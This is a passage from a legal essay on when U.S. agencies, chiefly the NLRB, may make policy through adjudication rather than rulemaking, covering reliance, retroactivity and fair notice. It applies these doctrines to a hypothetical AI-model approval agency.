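Leahy thought the decision would still push the Board toward rulemaking. If the regional director had not specifically told Wyman-Gordon to file a list, the Board could not have thrown out the election. The same would apply to the Board's other election standards, such as a 1953 ban on speeches on company time to mass meetings of employees in the 24 hours before a vote. Leahy expected the Board to find it cumbersome to write every requirement into every order. This seems optimistic, since the Board could paste the same paragraphs into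 all of them.

Black and Harlan disagreed about *Excelsior* but objected to Fortas's solution for much the same reason. Black wrote that Fortas apparently meant to rebuke the Board but had instead freed it from judicial control over its procedures. Harlan thought the result "completely trivialized" the APA's rulemaking requirements, because an agency could skip notice and comment, announce a standard, and then order companies to follow it one at a time. He saw little value in telling Wyman-Gordon that it had no duty until the Board ordered it to act, when the Board was ready to back its demand with a subpoena that courts would enforce.

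Leahy answered that the Court had enforced a different decision from the one it criticized. The Board may not make a general rule in a case, but it may tell a party to that case what to do, and it had done this properly with Wyman-Gordon. This reading of the APA is coherent, but it fits the facts less well because the Board had not really decided the question again.

Wyman-Gordon had argued against the list requirement in its own case. The acting regional director refused to consider the arguments because the Board had already rejected similar ones in *Excelsior* and he was "bound by it". The Board then declined to review his decision. Harlan concluded that the order rested on *Excelsior*, and that if this ground was invalid, *Chenery I* required the Court to send the case back.

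Fortas called this an "idle and useless formality". He had no doubt that the Board would issue the same order again, and he did not want judicial review to become a "ping-pong game". Leahy agreed. In *Chenery I* the SEC had not yet adopted the better reason that its lawyers gave the Court, but in *Excelsior* the Board had already explained why it required lists, and it would surely repeat those reasons.

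They were probably right about what the Board would do, but Harlan has the better argument. Young conceded that Wyman-Gordon knew about the requirement, but the company objected that it had no right to be heard before the Board adopted it. The Board had already decided by the time the company could object, and Fortas used that certainty as a reason not to make the Board listen. Young also described another employer, Teledyne, which had offered to pay a neutral organization to mail the union's material to its workers, but the Board refused that as well.

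A refusal addressed to Developer B would likewise be a new order, so a court that followed Fortas would not strike it down just because the agency had first announced the 400-hour figure improperly. Developer B would have a stronger case if the agency cited the announcement and refused to consider evidence that 250 well-chosen hours were enough. Fortas excused the Board from deciding again because the merits of the list requirement were "not seriously contestable", and he contrasted this with the complicated facts in *Chenery*. The amount of testing needed to make a model safe enough is much more contestable than the list requirement was.

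## NLRB v. Bell Aerospace and the limits of reliance and fair notice

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), five years after *Wyman-Gordon*, the Supreme Court reviewed another policy that the National Labor Relations Board had made without a rule. This time the Board had applied the policy to the company in the case. But the policy reversed a position the Board had held for years, and an appeals court had ruled that the Board could make such a change only through rulemaking. The Supreme Court disagreed. It added that an agency's reliance on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, and it mentioned several facts that would have helped the company had they been present.

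### The buyers at Wheatfield

Bell Aerospace designed and built aerospace products at a plant in Wheatfield, New York. Its 25 buyers chose suppliers, negotiated prices and placed orders. A buyer needed a superior's approval for any order over $5,000. But through smaller orders, one buyer could commit about $1.35 million of the company's credit over 19 months on his own authority, according to the Second Circuit's *Bell Aerospace Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1973).

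In July 1970 a union asked to represent the buyers. Bell replied that they were "managerial employees", whom federal labor law does not protect, and it had good grounds for thinking so. The Board had kept buyers out of other workers' bargaining units since the 1940s, and in 1956 it had concluded that Congress meant to exclude everyone allied with management. But the Board had just changed its position in a case about an Arkansas electric cooperative, deciding that managers could unionize unless this would create a conflict of interest in labor relations.

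Bell argued that unionized buyers would have a conflict of interest, because they might prefer suppliers with unions or want parts made in-house so that other unions at the plant got the work. The Board called this "unsupported conjecture" and ordered an election. As the Supreme Court later recounted, the buyers voted 15 to 9 for the union, Bell refused to bargain, and the Board ordered it to do so.

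### Judge Friendly's demand for a rule

Writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, Chief Judge Henry Friendly held that Congress had excluded all true managers from the law's protection, so the Board's new test was wrong. The Board could still find that some or all buyers were not true managers, but only by making a rule.

Friendly's first reason was the policy's reach. The Board was deciding about all of the hundreds of thousands of people who worked as buyers, not just the 25 in Wheatfield. He described the policy with a phrase from Justice Douglas's dissent in *Wyman-Gordon*, as one designed "to fit all cases at all times".

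He also thought that nothing had forced the Board to act through a case. When someone accuses an employer of an unfair labor practice, the parties have already acted and the Board has to say who was right. Friendly saw no such problem when a union merely asks for an election. (An application to approve an AI model falls somewhere in between, since the agency owes the applicant an answer but the applicant hasn't done anything wrong.)

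Friendly's last reason was that employers and unions had organized themselves in reliance on the old policy. He thought an agency that had held a position for so long should collect all the available information before giving it up. The Board had not even invited outside groups to comment, though it had done so in *Excelsior*. Friendly conceded that the change did not expose Bell to any new liability. He worried about the quality of the Board's decision more than about unfairness to Bell.

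The Second Circuit had asked the Board's lawyers whether the agency had ever made a substantive rule through notice and comment. They could name only one, on when the Board would take cases involving private colleges. They also pointed to pending proposals on racetracks and symphony orchestras. Judge Friendly attributed this to the Board's "congenital disinclination" to make rules.

### What the Supreme Court left open

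Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed with Friendly that the law excluded all managers. He sent the case back so the Board could decide whether these buyers were managers under the correct test. But he held that the Board could do this without making a rule.

Powell argued that Friendly's own figures supported deciding case by case. If hundreds of thousands of buyers worked for tens of thousands of businesses, their duties would vary widely, and a single standard would be of little use. The Board therefore had reason to go slowly and look at each company's buyers. Powell accepted that a rulemaking would let the Board hear from the rest of industry and labor, but he thought the Board could reasonably decide that the buyers and the company would give it enough information.

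No Justice dissented from this part of the decision. The four who dissented in part disagreed only about whether the law excluded managers. Douglas, whose words Friendly had quoted, joined Powell's opinion.

The decision covers less than later quotations from it suggest. Powell expressly declined to say whether the Board should have used rulemaking for its original change, which would have let most managers unionize, because that change was unlawful however the Board made it. He approved only the use of a case to settle the status of buyers, which depends heavily on facts. A fixed requirement of 400 testing hours for every AI developer would be harder to defend with his reasoning. If an agency prefers cases because every model is different, it should also be willing to consider whether a particular model needs fewer hours.

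Then came the exception. The Supreme Court said there "may be situations" in which reliance on adjudication would be an abuse of discretion or would violate the Board's statute. Powell did not describe one. He did explain why Bell's reliance on the old policy made no difference:

- Nobody had shown that employers would suffer such serious harm from their reliance that the Board should be unable to reconsider the question in a case.
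- The Board was not imposing a new liability for things people had done in good faith because of its earlier statements.
- The case did not involve fines or damages.

Powell did not say whether a company would need all of these facts or just one, or what a court should do for a company that had them. The court could make the agency write a rule, or it could let the new standard stand and protect that company from it. Lower courts have done both. The choice matters greatly to the rest of the industry, which remains subject to the new standard if the court lets it stand.

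### The D.C. Circuit's five factors

The usual way of protecting only the company is older than *Bell Aerospace*. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, established it in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. National Labor Relations Board* (1972), a case about a strike at a Coca-Cola bottling plant in Dallas.

The strike lasted from July to November 1966. The company had hired permanent replacements, and it took back only ten strikers right away. Over the next few months, 242 jobs opened through normal turnover, and the company filled them through newspaper advertisements and employment agencies. It told the union that any former striker who came in and applied would get "due consideration", but it did not seek them out.

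The Board's settled policy at the time allowed this, because an employer could treat a permanently replaced striker like any other new applicant as long as it did not discriminate. In June 1968 the Board reversed that policy in *Laidlaw* and held that employers had to offer former strikers such vacancies. In 1970 it applied *Laidlaw* to what the bottling company had done in 1966 and 1967. It ordered the company to reinstate the strikers with back pay, and to dismiss people hired after them if necessary.

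*Chenery II* had already told courts to weigh the harm of retroactivity against the harm to the statute's purposes. The D.C. Circuit listed five considerations to help with the weighing:

1. Is the agency deciding the question for the first time?
2. Does the new standard break abruptly with settled practice, or does it fill a gap in unsettled law?
3. How far did the party rely on the old standard?
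4. How heavy a burden would the retroactive order place on it?
5. How strongly does the statute call for applying the new standard anyway?

Almost all the factors favored the company. The Board had already announced its new standard in *Laidlaw*, so this was the second case. The old policy had been explicit and long-standing. The company had followed its lawyers' advice throughout, and the personnel manager testified that he had not thought the law required him to contact former strikers. The order would have made the company pay for conduct that the Board had called lawful. On the last factor, the court agreed that strikers' rights were important but doubted that back pay was needed to protect them here, since there was no evidence that the company was hostile to the union and it had offered the strikers jobs promptly after *Laidlaw*.

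The court therefore refused to enforce the order for the period before December 1967, when a Supreme Court decision gave employers some warning that the policy might change. It let the Board consider remedies for vacancies after January 15, 1968, which gave the company about four weeks to take account of the decision.

*Laidlaw* itself survived, and other employers lost similar arguments. An appeals court had upheld back pay against the Laidlaw company, whose plant manager had wanted to replace strikers quickly to get rid of "troublemakers". Friendly's court had upheld back pay against a lace manufacturer because the events in that case came after the Supreme Court's warning. The manufacturer had asked the judges to stop shedding "crocodile tears" over the Board's refusal to make rules and to act on their complaint. Friendly replied that he would wait for a stronger case. *Bell Aerospace*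 came before him the next year, and he presumably considered it strong enough.

The first factor may look odd, since the party in the first case had the least warning. The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for it. Someone who persuades an agency to change a bad policy should benefit from the change, or people will have little reason to try. And the plurality in *Wyman-Gordon* had suggested that a standard looks like a rule if the agency doesn't apply it in the case that announces it. Both concerns are weaker in later cases, so an agency can apply its new standard in the first case and spare later parties who acted before the announcement. This solves part of the problem the Board had with *Excelsior*, but it doesn't help the party in the first case.

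The five factors would not help Developer B much in the invented example. The court treated other parties as unable to claim reliance on an old standard once the agency had first announced a new one. If Developer B did its testing after the agency published its approval of Developer A, it had notice of the new standard. Its case would be better if it had finished its 250 hours of testing before then, and better still if the agency had previously told developers that 250 hours was enough.

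Some, but not all, other courts have adopted the factors. In *Beneli v. NLRB*, the Ninth Circuit used a five-factor test to uphold the Board's decision to apply a new standard only in future cases. The worker, who lost under the old standard, had wanted the new one applied. The opinion says the Board usually applies new policies to every pending case unless the balance of harms weighs against it. According to a list of later citations on the legal website Syfert, the Fifth Circuit said in 2020 that other circuits used the five factors but that it had not adopted them.

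Courts and scholars also disagree about who should do the weighing. The D.C. Circuit called the balance a question of law on which judges owe the agency no special deference. Deacon would treat it as a policy choice, so a court would defer once the agency had reasonably explained it. He would also give agencies more room to be lenient by dropping the apparent rule from *Wyman-Gordon* against announcing a standard in a case without applying it to the party in that case. Critics want agencies to have less freedom. Deacon quotes law professors Kristin Hickman and Aaron Nielson, who borrow a D.C. Circuit phrase to call new duties applied to past conduct "literally Orwellian".

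Deacon's approach fits statutes that give the agency real discretion over transitions. Its weakness is that the agency has an interest in the outcome. For example, the Board did not deny that the bottling company had relied on the old policy, but still thought the company should pay.

### Ford Motor and the attempt to require rules

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, took up the other possibility in *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982) and told the Federal Trade Commission to make a rule. The case concerned Francis Ford, a car dealership in Oregon. When a customer stopped paying, the dealership repossessed the car, credited the customer with the car's wholesale value, and charged the customer for overhead and lost profits as well as repairs. It then sold the car at the retail price and kept the difference.

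The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) admitted that this was normal in the industry. It brought cases against Ford, Chrysler, General Motors, their finance companies and three dealers, and everyone except Francis Ford settled. A national association of car dealers tried to join the case to protect its members, but the FTC went ahead without it. The FTC then ordered Francis Ford to credit customers with the "best possible" value of their cars and to stop charging them for overhead and lost profits.

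The court set the order aside. It read one of its earlier decisions to mean that an agency may use a case to address a particular violation of existing law but needs a rule to change the law for a whole industry. The FTC said its order would have only local effect, but it had relied on a provision of commercial law that 49 states had enacted almost word for word, and it had attached a summary of the decision, apparently so that other dealers would learn of it. The FTC was also writing a rule on much the same credit practices. The judges also saw no sign that dealers could have known the FTC's view of the law.

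Taken literally, this would end most policymaking by adjudication, because almost any reasoned decision changes the law a little for someone else. It is also hard to reconcile with *Bell Aerospace*, where Friendly's point about the number of buyers affected did not persuade the Supreme Court. The Ninth Circuit panel also misread the opinion. Powell doubted that a general standard for buyers would be useful, but the panel quoted him as if he doubted that courts could state a general standard for when agencies must make rules.

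Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. He warned that without a rehearing, agencies would have to ask the court to "limit, narrow, and explain away" the opinion one case at a time. He suggested that his colleagues might accept a narrower reading, under which an agency may not adopt a standard in a case while it is still considering the same standard as a rule. The Supreme Court also declined to hear the case.

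The Ninth Circuit adopted Reinhardt's narrower reading less than two years later in *Cities of Anaheim v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1984), with Reinhardt as one of the judges. Five California cities bought electricity from a utility that wanted to raise its rates. The commission could suspend the increase for up to five months while it investigated. In an earlier case, it had announced that it would suspend an increase for only one day if no more than 10% of the increase looked excessive. The cities cited *Ford* and argued that the commission should have made this policy by rule.

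The court disagreed and listed two exceptions to an agency's freedom to make policy through individual cases. An agency may not cause undue hardship by suddenly changing direction when people have relied on its past policy. And it may not use a case to get around rulemaking, for example by amending a rule it has just made or by replacing a rulemaking that is still under way. The court put *Ford* in the last category.

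Neither exception helped the cities. They had not acted in reliance on the old policy, the new one mostly refined the commission's existing practice, and they would get a refund if the rates turned out to be too high. The Ninth Circuit cited its 1978 decision about Mrs. Ruangswang as an example of real hardship. She had made an investment that qualified her for an immigration exemption under the wording of a regulation. The immigration service then published a decision that narrowed the definition of an investor, and she faced deportation.

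So *Ford* still has some force when an agency proposes a rule and then, before finishing the rulemaking, imposes the same requirement through adjudication. Suppose the AI agency had proposed a rule requiring 400 hours of adversarial testing, commenters had objected that hours were a poor measure, and the agency had then imposed the 400 hours in its next approval. Developer B could use *Ford* even on the narrow reading. If the agency had never proposed a rule, *Ford* would probably not help.

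### Fair notice

Reliance is about an agency that changes its position. A company may also be surprised by an agency that never stated a clear position, and fair notice covers that situation. Fair notice means that the government should not punish someone for breaking a requirement they could not have identified beforehand. The principle comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, although courts also use it when they interpret statutes and regulations.

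*General Electric v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1995, is the usual example. General Electric was disposing of electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. It flushed the transformers with a solvent, then distilled the dirty solvent so it could reuse most of it and burn the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said its regulations required the company to burn all the dirty solvent immediately, and fined the company $25,000.

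The judges accepted the EPA's reading of its regulations as permissible but threw out the fine and the finding of violation, because a careful reader would not have known that the EPA read them that way. Even parts of the EPA had disagreed about what the regulations meant. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have worked out what the agency expected with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements.

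General Electric therefore won its case, but it lost the argument about distillation and, now that it knew the EPA's view, would have to follow it. The EPA had made these regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which does not guarantee fair notice if the final text is unclear.

*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012) shows a milder form of the same concern. Two drug company representatives, whose job was to encourage doctors to prescribe the company's products, sued for overtime pay. The law exempted "outside salesmen", and drug companies had treated their representatives as exempt for decades without objection from the Department of Labor. The department then argued in court briefs that they were not exempt, because they did not transfer ownership of anything. Courts at the time normally deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. The Supreme Court refused to, reasoning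 that deference would unfairly surprise companies with very large liabilities for conduct well before the department announced its view. It then interpreted the exemption for itself and ruled for the company, by 5 votes to 4.

No agency had fined SmithKline, so the Court had no penalty to cancel. The department lost only the advantage it would normally have had in court.

Neither of these standards came from an earlier adjudication, but the one in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, which the Supreme Court also decided in 2012, did. In a 2004 case, the Federal Communications Commission had announced that it could treat even a single brief expletive on television as indecent. It then applied that policy to programs that had aired before the announcement. The Court set aside the resulting orders for lack of fair notice but left the policy in place. One network had paid no fine, but the Court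 thought an official finding of indecency was serious enough to require fair notice, partly because the agency could hold it against the network later.

A developer that only wants approval for a new model will struggle to make this argument, because the agency hasn't punished it and a refusal doesn't take away anything it already had. The argument is much stronger for a developer that already has approval. Developer A agreed to halt its model after serious incidents. If the agency decided in someone else's case that a near miss counts as a serious incident, and then fined Developer A for continuing to run its model after a near miss the year before, Developer A could argue that it had no notice that near misses counted.

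### Three different outcomes

Companies often put all of these objections in the same brief, but a court that agrees with them can do very different things:

| Objection | What the court does | What happens to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The company had no fair notice | Cancels the fine or the finding of violation | It applies once the agency has made it clear |
| Retroactive application is too unfair | Refuses back pay or other relief for the earlier period | It applies to later conduct |
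| The agency should have made a rule | Sets aside the order | The agency has to go through notice and comment first |

Courts rarely order the last of these. Deacon describes decisions holding that an agency exceeded the limit in *Chenery II* as "few and far between", and *Ford* was one of the broadest until the same court narrowed it. Most of the successful challenges he and others discuss involve something more than a wide effect on an industry, such as an agency contradicting its own recent regulation.

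Judges are more willing to limit retroactivity. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit observed that courts had "not infrequently" done so, citing five examples from four other appeals courts. Courts still usually allow agencies to apply new policies retroactively, since agencies win whenever the law was unsettled or something had hinted at the change. The D.C. and Ninth Circuits have the most developed tests for retroactivity. Fair notice defenses also often succeed when there is a fine and the requirement was truly obscure, but they rarely succeed without a penalty or something like one.

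This pattern makes sense from a judge's point of view. Cancelling one company's fine lets the agency continue its policy, while ordering the agency to make a rule can delay the policy for years. But this approach does little for those outside the case. Even if the company in the case escapes the new standard, its competitors will still have to follow it without having been consulted.

### Where the doctrines stand in 2025 and 2026

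In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), vaping companies argued that the FDA should have made its approval standards for e-cigarettes by rule. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion noted that this would be "in tension" with *Chenery II*, in a passage that The Regulatory Review quotes, but the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide the point. The Justices called it complicated, said it went beyond the question they had agreed to hear, and complained that the parties had not briefed it properly. A developer could still raise the argument under an AI approval statute, and much would depend on the statute's wording.

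The Court was less receptive to claims of reliance. The FDA had published guidance in 2020 that prioritized enforcement against cartridge-based e-cigarettes, and the vaping companies sold a different kind. The Court found that the guidance had not created a safe harbor for them. It also held that a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) highlights this line. If an AI developer kept selling its models during a grace period because it assumed the agency would stay lenient, its reliance claim would therefore be weak.

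The companies did better with their argument about marketing plans. The FDA had told applicants that these plans would be "critical", and then it did not look at these companies' plans at all. Before the Supreme Court, it no longer disputed this and argued only that the mistake had made no difference, because it had rejected other companies with nearly identical plans. The Court sent that question back to the appeals court. An agency's express assurances thus give companies a stronger claim than its silence does, even if the remedy is only reconsideration.

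The Court asked whether the FDA had changed its position and explained the change. A 2026 D.C. Circuit ruling raised some doubt about how such challenges work when an agency changes its reading of a statute, but a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that the change-in-position doctrine survives.

In March 2026, in *Brown-Forman*, the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to reject *Cemex*, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview. *Cemex* is a 2023 decision in which the Board made it easier to order employers to bargain with unions that had lost elections. *Brown-Forman* is the most important recent test of the Board's power to make policy by deciding cases.

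The Ninth Circuit then reviewed the *Cemex* decision itself, including whether the Board could apply the new standard retroactively to the cement company in that case. On April 21, 2026, a divided panel upheld the bargaining order under the Board's older standard. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board's Cemex Doctrine Ignored in Ninth Circuit Review* (2026), the judges said they therefore did not need to resolve the retroactivity dispute. The law firm Proskauer's *Cemex Status Quo* notes that the decision is unpublished, so it will carry little weight as precedent.

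## What the National Labor Relations Board's record shows

The National Labor Relations Board has had the power to make rules since 1935, but it has nearly always made policy by deciding cases. Few agencies have a longer record of doing so, and the Board has also made a few rules that allow a comparison. The standards it set in cases have changed back and forth with its membership, which is why lawyers usually cite its record against adjudication. Some of its rules have changed back and forth too, and its most durable rule grew out of years of cases.

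### The critics' evidence

Cornelius Peck, a law professor, wrote in 1961 that the Board's rulemaking powers had atrophied. He worried most that the Board was making policy for employers and workers across the country without looking at their circumstances or giving them a chance to speak. It relied instead on whatever evidence the two sides in a case offered to help them win. Peck (1968) returned to the subject in *Critique of the National Labor Relations Board's Performance in Policy Formulation*, two years after *Excelsior*.

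This problem was harder to fix because the labor statute has apparently barred the Board since 1947 from hiring anyone for "economic analysis". Lubbers (2010), in *The Potential of Rulemaking by the NLRB*, reports that one senator seemed to fear the Board would otherwise gather its own evidence, unknown to the parties, and use it to decide cases.

David Shapiro compared adjudication and rulemaking more broadly in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1965. He thought cases were useful when an agency does not yet understand a problem. But a rulemaking lets more people take part, normally governs only future conduct, and produces a text that people can find. Shapiro also suspected that agencies like cases partly because they can depart from a precedent more easily than from a regulation, a flexibility that would also make the law less stable for companies.

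The Administrative Conference of the United States largely sided with the critics in its 1991 Recommendation 91-5. It observed that the Board heard only the evidence the parties chose to offer, and could not address a problem until someone brought the right case. The supporting study, by law professor Mark Grunewald, listed nine articles that criticized the Board's practice and one that defended it.

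Even so, ACUS accepted that the Board would "justifiably continue" to make policy in cases, and asked only that it add rules where appropriate. Its list of factors to consider included the need for outside data, the number of people affected, their reliance on the old policy, and the need to set policy promptly in a new area. The last factor is in some tension with *Chenery II*, where Justice Murphy treated an agency's inexperience as a reason to proceed case by case.

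The critics' best evidence comes from the Board's hospital cases. In 1974 Congress extended federal labor law to nonprofit hospitals and warned the Board against dividing their staff into too many bargaining units, the groups of workers who vote and bargain together. The Board then spent more than a decade deciding the proper units one hospital at a time, changing its tests and disagreeing with the appeals courts along the way.

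Hospitals and unions had been paying lawyers to dispute questions that the Board almost always answered the same way. When the Board finally counted its published cases, it found that it had approved separate units for registered nurses in 24 of 25, for technical staff in 18 of 18, and for business-office clerks in 8 of 8. The American Hospital Association (2026) quotes these figures from the Board's 1988 notice in a brief to the Board.

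### Bargaining units outside hospitals

In other workplaces, the standard for bargaining units changed three times in a little over eleven years. Unions often ask for a small unit because it leaves them fewer workers to persuade, and employers often respond that it must include more workers.

In *Specialty Healthcare* (August 2011), a union wanted to represent the nursing assistants at a nursing home in Mobile, Alabama, and the employer wanted to add other staff to the bargaining unit. The Board held that an employer seeking a larger unit must show that the extra workers share an "overwhelming community of interest" with the group the union chose. That is hard to show, so the decision favored small units.

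In *PCC Structurals* (December 2017), a case about roughly 100 welders at a metal-casting company in Oregon, the Board overruled *Specialty Healthcare* and began asking whether the interests of workers in the proposed bargaining unit were sufficiently distinct from those of the workers left out. In *American Steel Construction* (December 2022), a case about a group of field ironworkers, the Board overruled *PCC Structurals* and restored the 2011 *Specialty Healthcare* test.

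The Board's membership changed much more in those years than welding or nursing did. The President appoints its five members to staggered five-year terms, and by custom three of them come from the President's party. Democrats held the majority in 2011 and 2022 and Republicans held it in 2017, and each time the members of the other party dissented.

Such shifts were not new. In *Politics and the Effect on the National Labor Relations Board's Adjudicative and Rulemaking Processes* (2015), Gould, who chaired the Board in the 1990s, traces them back to the Eisenhower years. Grunewald's list of articles includes "Policy Oscillation at the Labor Board", a 1985 article by law professor Samuel Estreicher.

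The swings probably also encourage delay, because an employer that loses under one majority's standard has a reason to keep litigating until the majority changes.

### The defense of deciding cases

The Board has defended making policy case by case mainly by arguing that rules are slow to amend and industry changes quickly. Phillips (2021, *Administrative Law Review*) also lists speed and gradual development among the benefits. Defenders add that an agency learns from real disputes and can correct a mistake in the next case.

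The hospital cases support the argument that agencies learn by deciding cases. The Board could confidently say that nurses belonged in their own unit because it had looked at nurses in many hospitals, and the Supreme Court cited this experience when it upheld the resulting rule. But this is a better argument for starting with cases than for continuing with them for so long, since the answer for nurses must have been fairly clear well before the twenty-fifth decision.

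The argument about speed is harder to assess. The Board can change the law immediately once it has a suitable case, and in December 2017 it reversed five precedents in a single week. But a suitable case can take years to arrive. The Board's February 2026 ruling on whether the waste company Browning-Ferris was a joint employer was its third on the question, in a dispute that began more than a dozen years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*. The hospital rule took less than two years to write, even with public hearings that Grunewald considered "procedural overkill", and two more years to get through the courts.

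Agencies once saw rulemaking as the quick option. Antonin Scalia wrote in *Making Law Without Making Rules* (Regulation, 1981) that its lighter procedures had been its greatest attraction for agencies. Congress and successive presidents have since added many requirements to rulemaking, but Lubbers notes that most of those imposed by presidents do not apply to independent agencies such as the Board. The Board therefore has less excuse than many other agencies for avoiding rulemaking.

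The Board has also overestimated how quickly it would decide cases. In 1988 the Supreme Court limited what unions could charge workers who did not want to join. In 1992 the Board proposed a rule to carry out the decision. It withdrew the rule in 1996, almost eight years after the Court ruled, explaining that its pending cases could resolve the remaining issues more quickly.

Every Board majority that changed the bargaining-unit test believed it was correcting a mistake. A company reading the three decisions would have had trouble telling whether the test changed because the Board had learned from experience or because its membership had changed.

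The more persuasive defense of adjudication may be political. Garden (2015), in *Toward Politically Stable NLRB Lawmaking*, argues that courts are less likely to overturn gradual changes made in cases, and that the Board loses less when they do. A rule also has to go to Congress, which can vote to disapprove it. Garden concludes that the Board may reasonably prefer cases to rules whenever it has the choice.

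### How stable the Board's rules have been

If rules are more stable than precedents, the Board's own rules should have changed less often than its precedents. Its early rules on colleges, orchestras and racetracks provide little evidence either way, and Lubbers found that the college and orchestra proposals drew only 33 and 26 comments, respectively.

The hospital rule took far more work. The Board proposed it in July 1987, heard 144 witnesses in three cities, received 315 written comments, revised the proposal and issued a final rule in April 1989. The rule allows only eight kinds of bargaining unit in most acute-care hospitals. The American Hospital Association sued, arguing among other things that the statute required the Board to decide on units case by case. A district court blocked the rule, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in 1991.

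The hospital rule has lasted ever since, while the Board changed the test for other workplaces in 2011, 2017 and 2022. The nursing home in *Specialty Healthcare* fell under that changing test only because the hospital rule excludes nursing homes. The American Hospital Association, which once opposed the rule, asked the Board in 2026 to apply it broadly because the association's members had relied on it for more than three decades.

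That request came in a case where the hospital rule's stable text did not settle whether the rule applied. A Minnesota union wanted to represent about 400 nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar staff at nine hospitals and roughly 51 clinics belonging to one employer. A regional director decided that the hospital rule did not cover such a mixed group and applied *American Steel* instead. In July 2026, the Board agreed to review that decision in *Essentia Health and Minnesota Nurses Association* (2026).

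The association argues, correctly as a general matter of law, that the Board cannot amend a rule through a case. It also estimates that the regional director's reading would exclude about 3,500 of the country's 5,000 acute-care hospitals from the rule, because most hospitals now belong to larger systems. The estimate comes from an advocate, and a hospital's staff could presumably still ask for a unit limited to that hospital. But by adopting that reading, the Board could greatly reduce the rule's practical reach without amending it.

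The joint-employer standard has been much less stable. It determines when a company shares responsibility for another firm's workers, as a franchisor might for a franchisee's restaurant staff, and therefore must bargain with their union. The main question is whether the company must exercise direct control over those workers, or whether indirect control or an unused contractual right to control them is enough.

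| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | In *Browning-Ferris*, the Board holds that indirect or unused control can be enough |
| December 2017 | In *Hy-Brand*, the Board requires direct control again |
| February 2018 | The Board withdraws *Hy-Brand* because one member should not have taken part |
| February 2020 | The Board issues a rule requiring "substantial direct and immediate control" |
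| October 2023 | The Board issues a broader rule to replace the 2020 one |
| March 2024 | A federal court in Texas strikes down the 2023 rule before it takes effect |
| February 2026 | The Board puts the 2020 text back in its regulations |

The 2020 rule made the policy harder to reverse. Under President Biden, the Board could not drop it by deciding a case, as it did with *PCC Structurals*. It had to write a new rule, and the 2020 standard remained in force throughout.

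But this stability depended heavily on the Texas court, which was hearing a lawsuit by business groups. According to JD Supra's *Joint Employer Whiplash Continues*, the court thought the 2023 rule could make a company a joint employer without meaningful evidence of actual control. Opponents of a rule can often sue before the agency has applied it to anyone, whereas Wyman-Gordon had to disobey an order first. ACUS had asked Congress to send such lawsuits directly to an appeals court, but the business groups could still start in a district court.

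The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) restored the 2020 rule's text without a comment period, on the ground that the Board was only carrying out the court's decision. The 2020 rule may not last either, because a union has challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. According to Fox Rothschild's *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, the union argues that, under the common law, a right to control workers can make a company their employer even if the company never uses that right. In a one-line item on November 17, 2026, the labor law blog OnLabor described the D.C. Circuit as looking to overturn the rule.

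The Board's rules on how to run union elections have changed almost as regularly as its precedents. A Democratic majority sped up elections in 2014, a Republican majority slowed them down in 2019, and a Democratic majority restored most of the 2014 procedures in 2023. Both houses of Congress voted to disapprove the 2014 rule, but the president vetoed the resolution. The Board issued the 2019 rule without taking comments, on the grounds that it was procedural. Center for Progressive Reform's *Federal District Court Rebuffs Trump Labor Board for Shirking Rulemaking Requirements* describes how a judge set most of that rule aside because the Board hadn't taken comments. An appeals court later revived part of it.

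Other attempts at rulemaking failed altogether. Two appeals courts struck down a 2011 rule requiring employers to post a notice of workers' rights. In 1998 the Board abandoned a rule on bargaining units at single locations, after Congress had barred it for three consecutive years from spending money to finish the rule.

A rule slows a new Board majority that wants to change policy, but does not stop it. The hospital rule probably lasted because the Board already knew the answers and both sides could accept them. The joint-employer question has no settled answer, and rulemaking did not produce one.

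### Outside briefs, three votes and non-acquiescence

Some of the Board's practices provide part of what a rule would. It sometimes invites outsiders to file briefs before it changes an important standard, as it did less openly in *Excelsior*. This brings in more arguments, but mostly from organizations that already have lawyers. Garden makes the same point, since most people would find it easier to write a comment than a legal brief. In *Essentia*, the Board allowed two weeks and 20 pages for briefs. *AHA Urges NLRB To Adopt Broad Application Of Hospital Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports competing briefs from the American Hospital Association and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

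The Board can also reverse precedent without inviting outside briefs. Maddy Joseph, a Harvard law student writing on OnLabor, examined the Board's five reversals of December 2017. The Board had not asked for outside briefs in any of them. It had also overturned precedents that the parties had not challenged, without warning them that it might. Joseph found no procedural rule that the Board had clearly broken. Under its regulation, the Board "may" invite briefs, and courts would struggle to enforce that wording.

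It is also unclear how often the briefs change anything. The Board invited them in *Specialty Healthcare* and *American Steel* but not in *PCC Structurals*, and all three outcomes were predictable from the majority's political party. The briefs may still have improved the reasoning or affected the details.

A second habit is meant to slow reversals. By tradition, the Board overturns a precedent only if at least three members vote to do so, even when a smaller majority could decide the case. In July 2026 the Board had two Republicans and one Democrat. In *Essentia*, the two Republicans noted that they had not taken part in *American Steel* and expressed no opinion on whether it was right. The Senate confirmed a third Republican in August, and Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported the new majority's first reversal the following month. The tradition prevents some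 sudden changes while seats are empty, but it has little effect once the President's party has its usual three members. No statute requires the Board to follow it.

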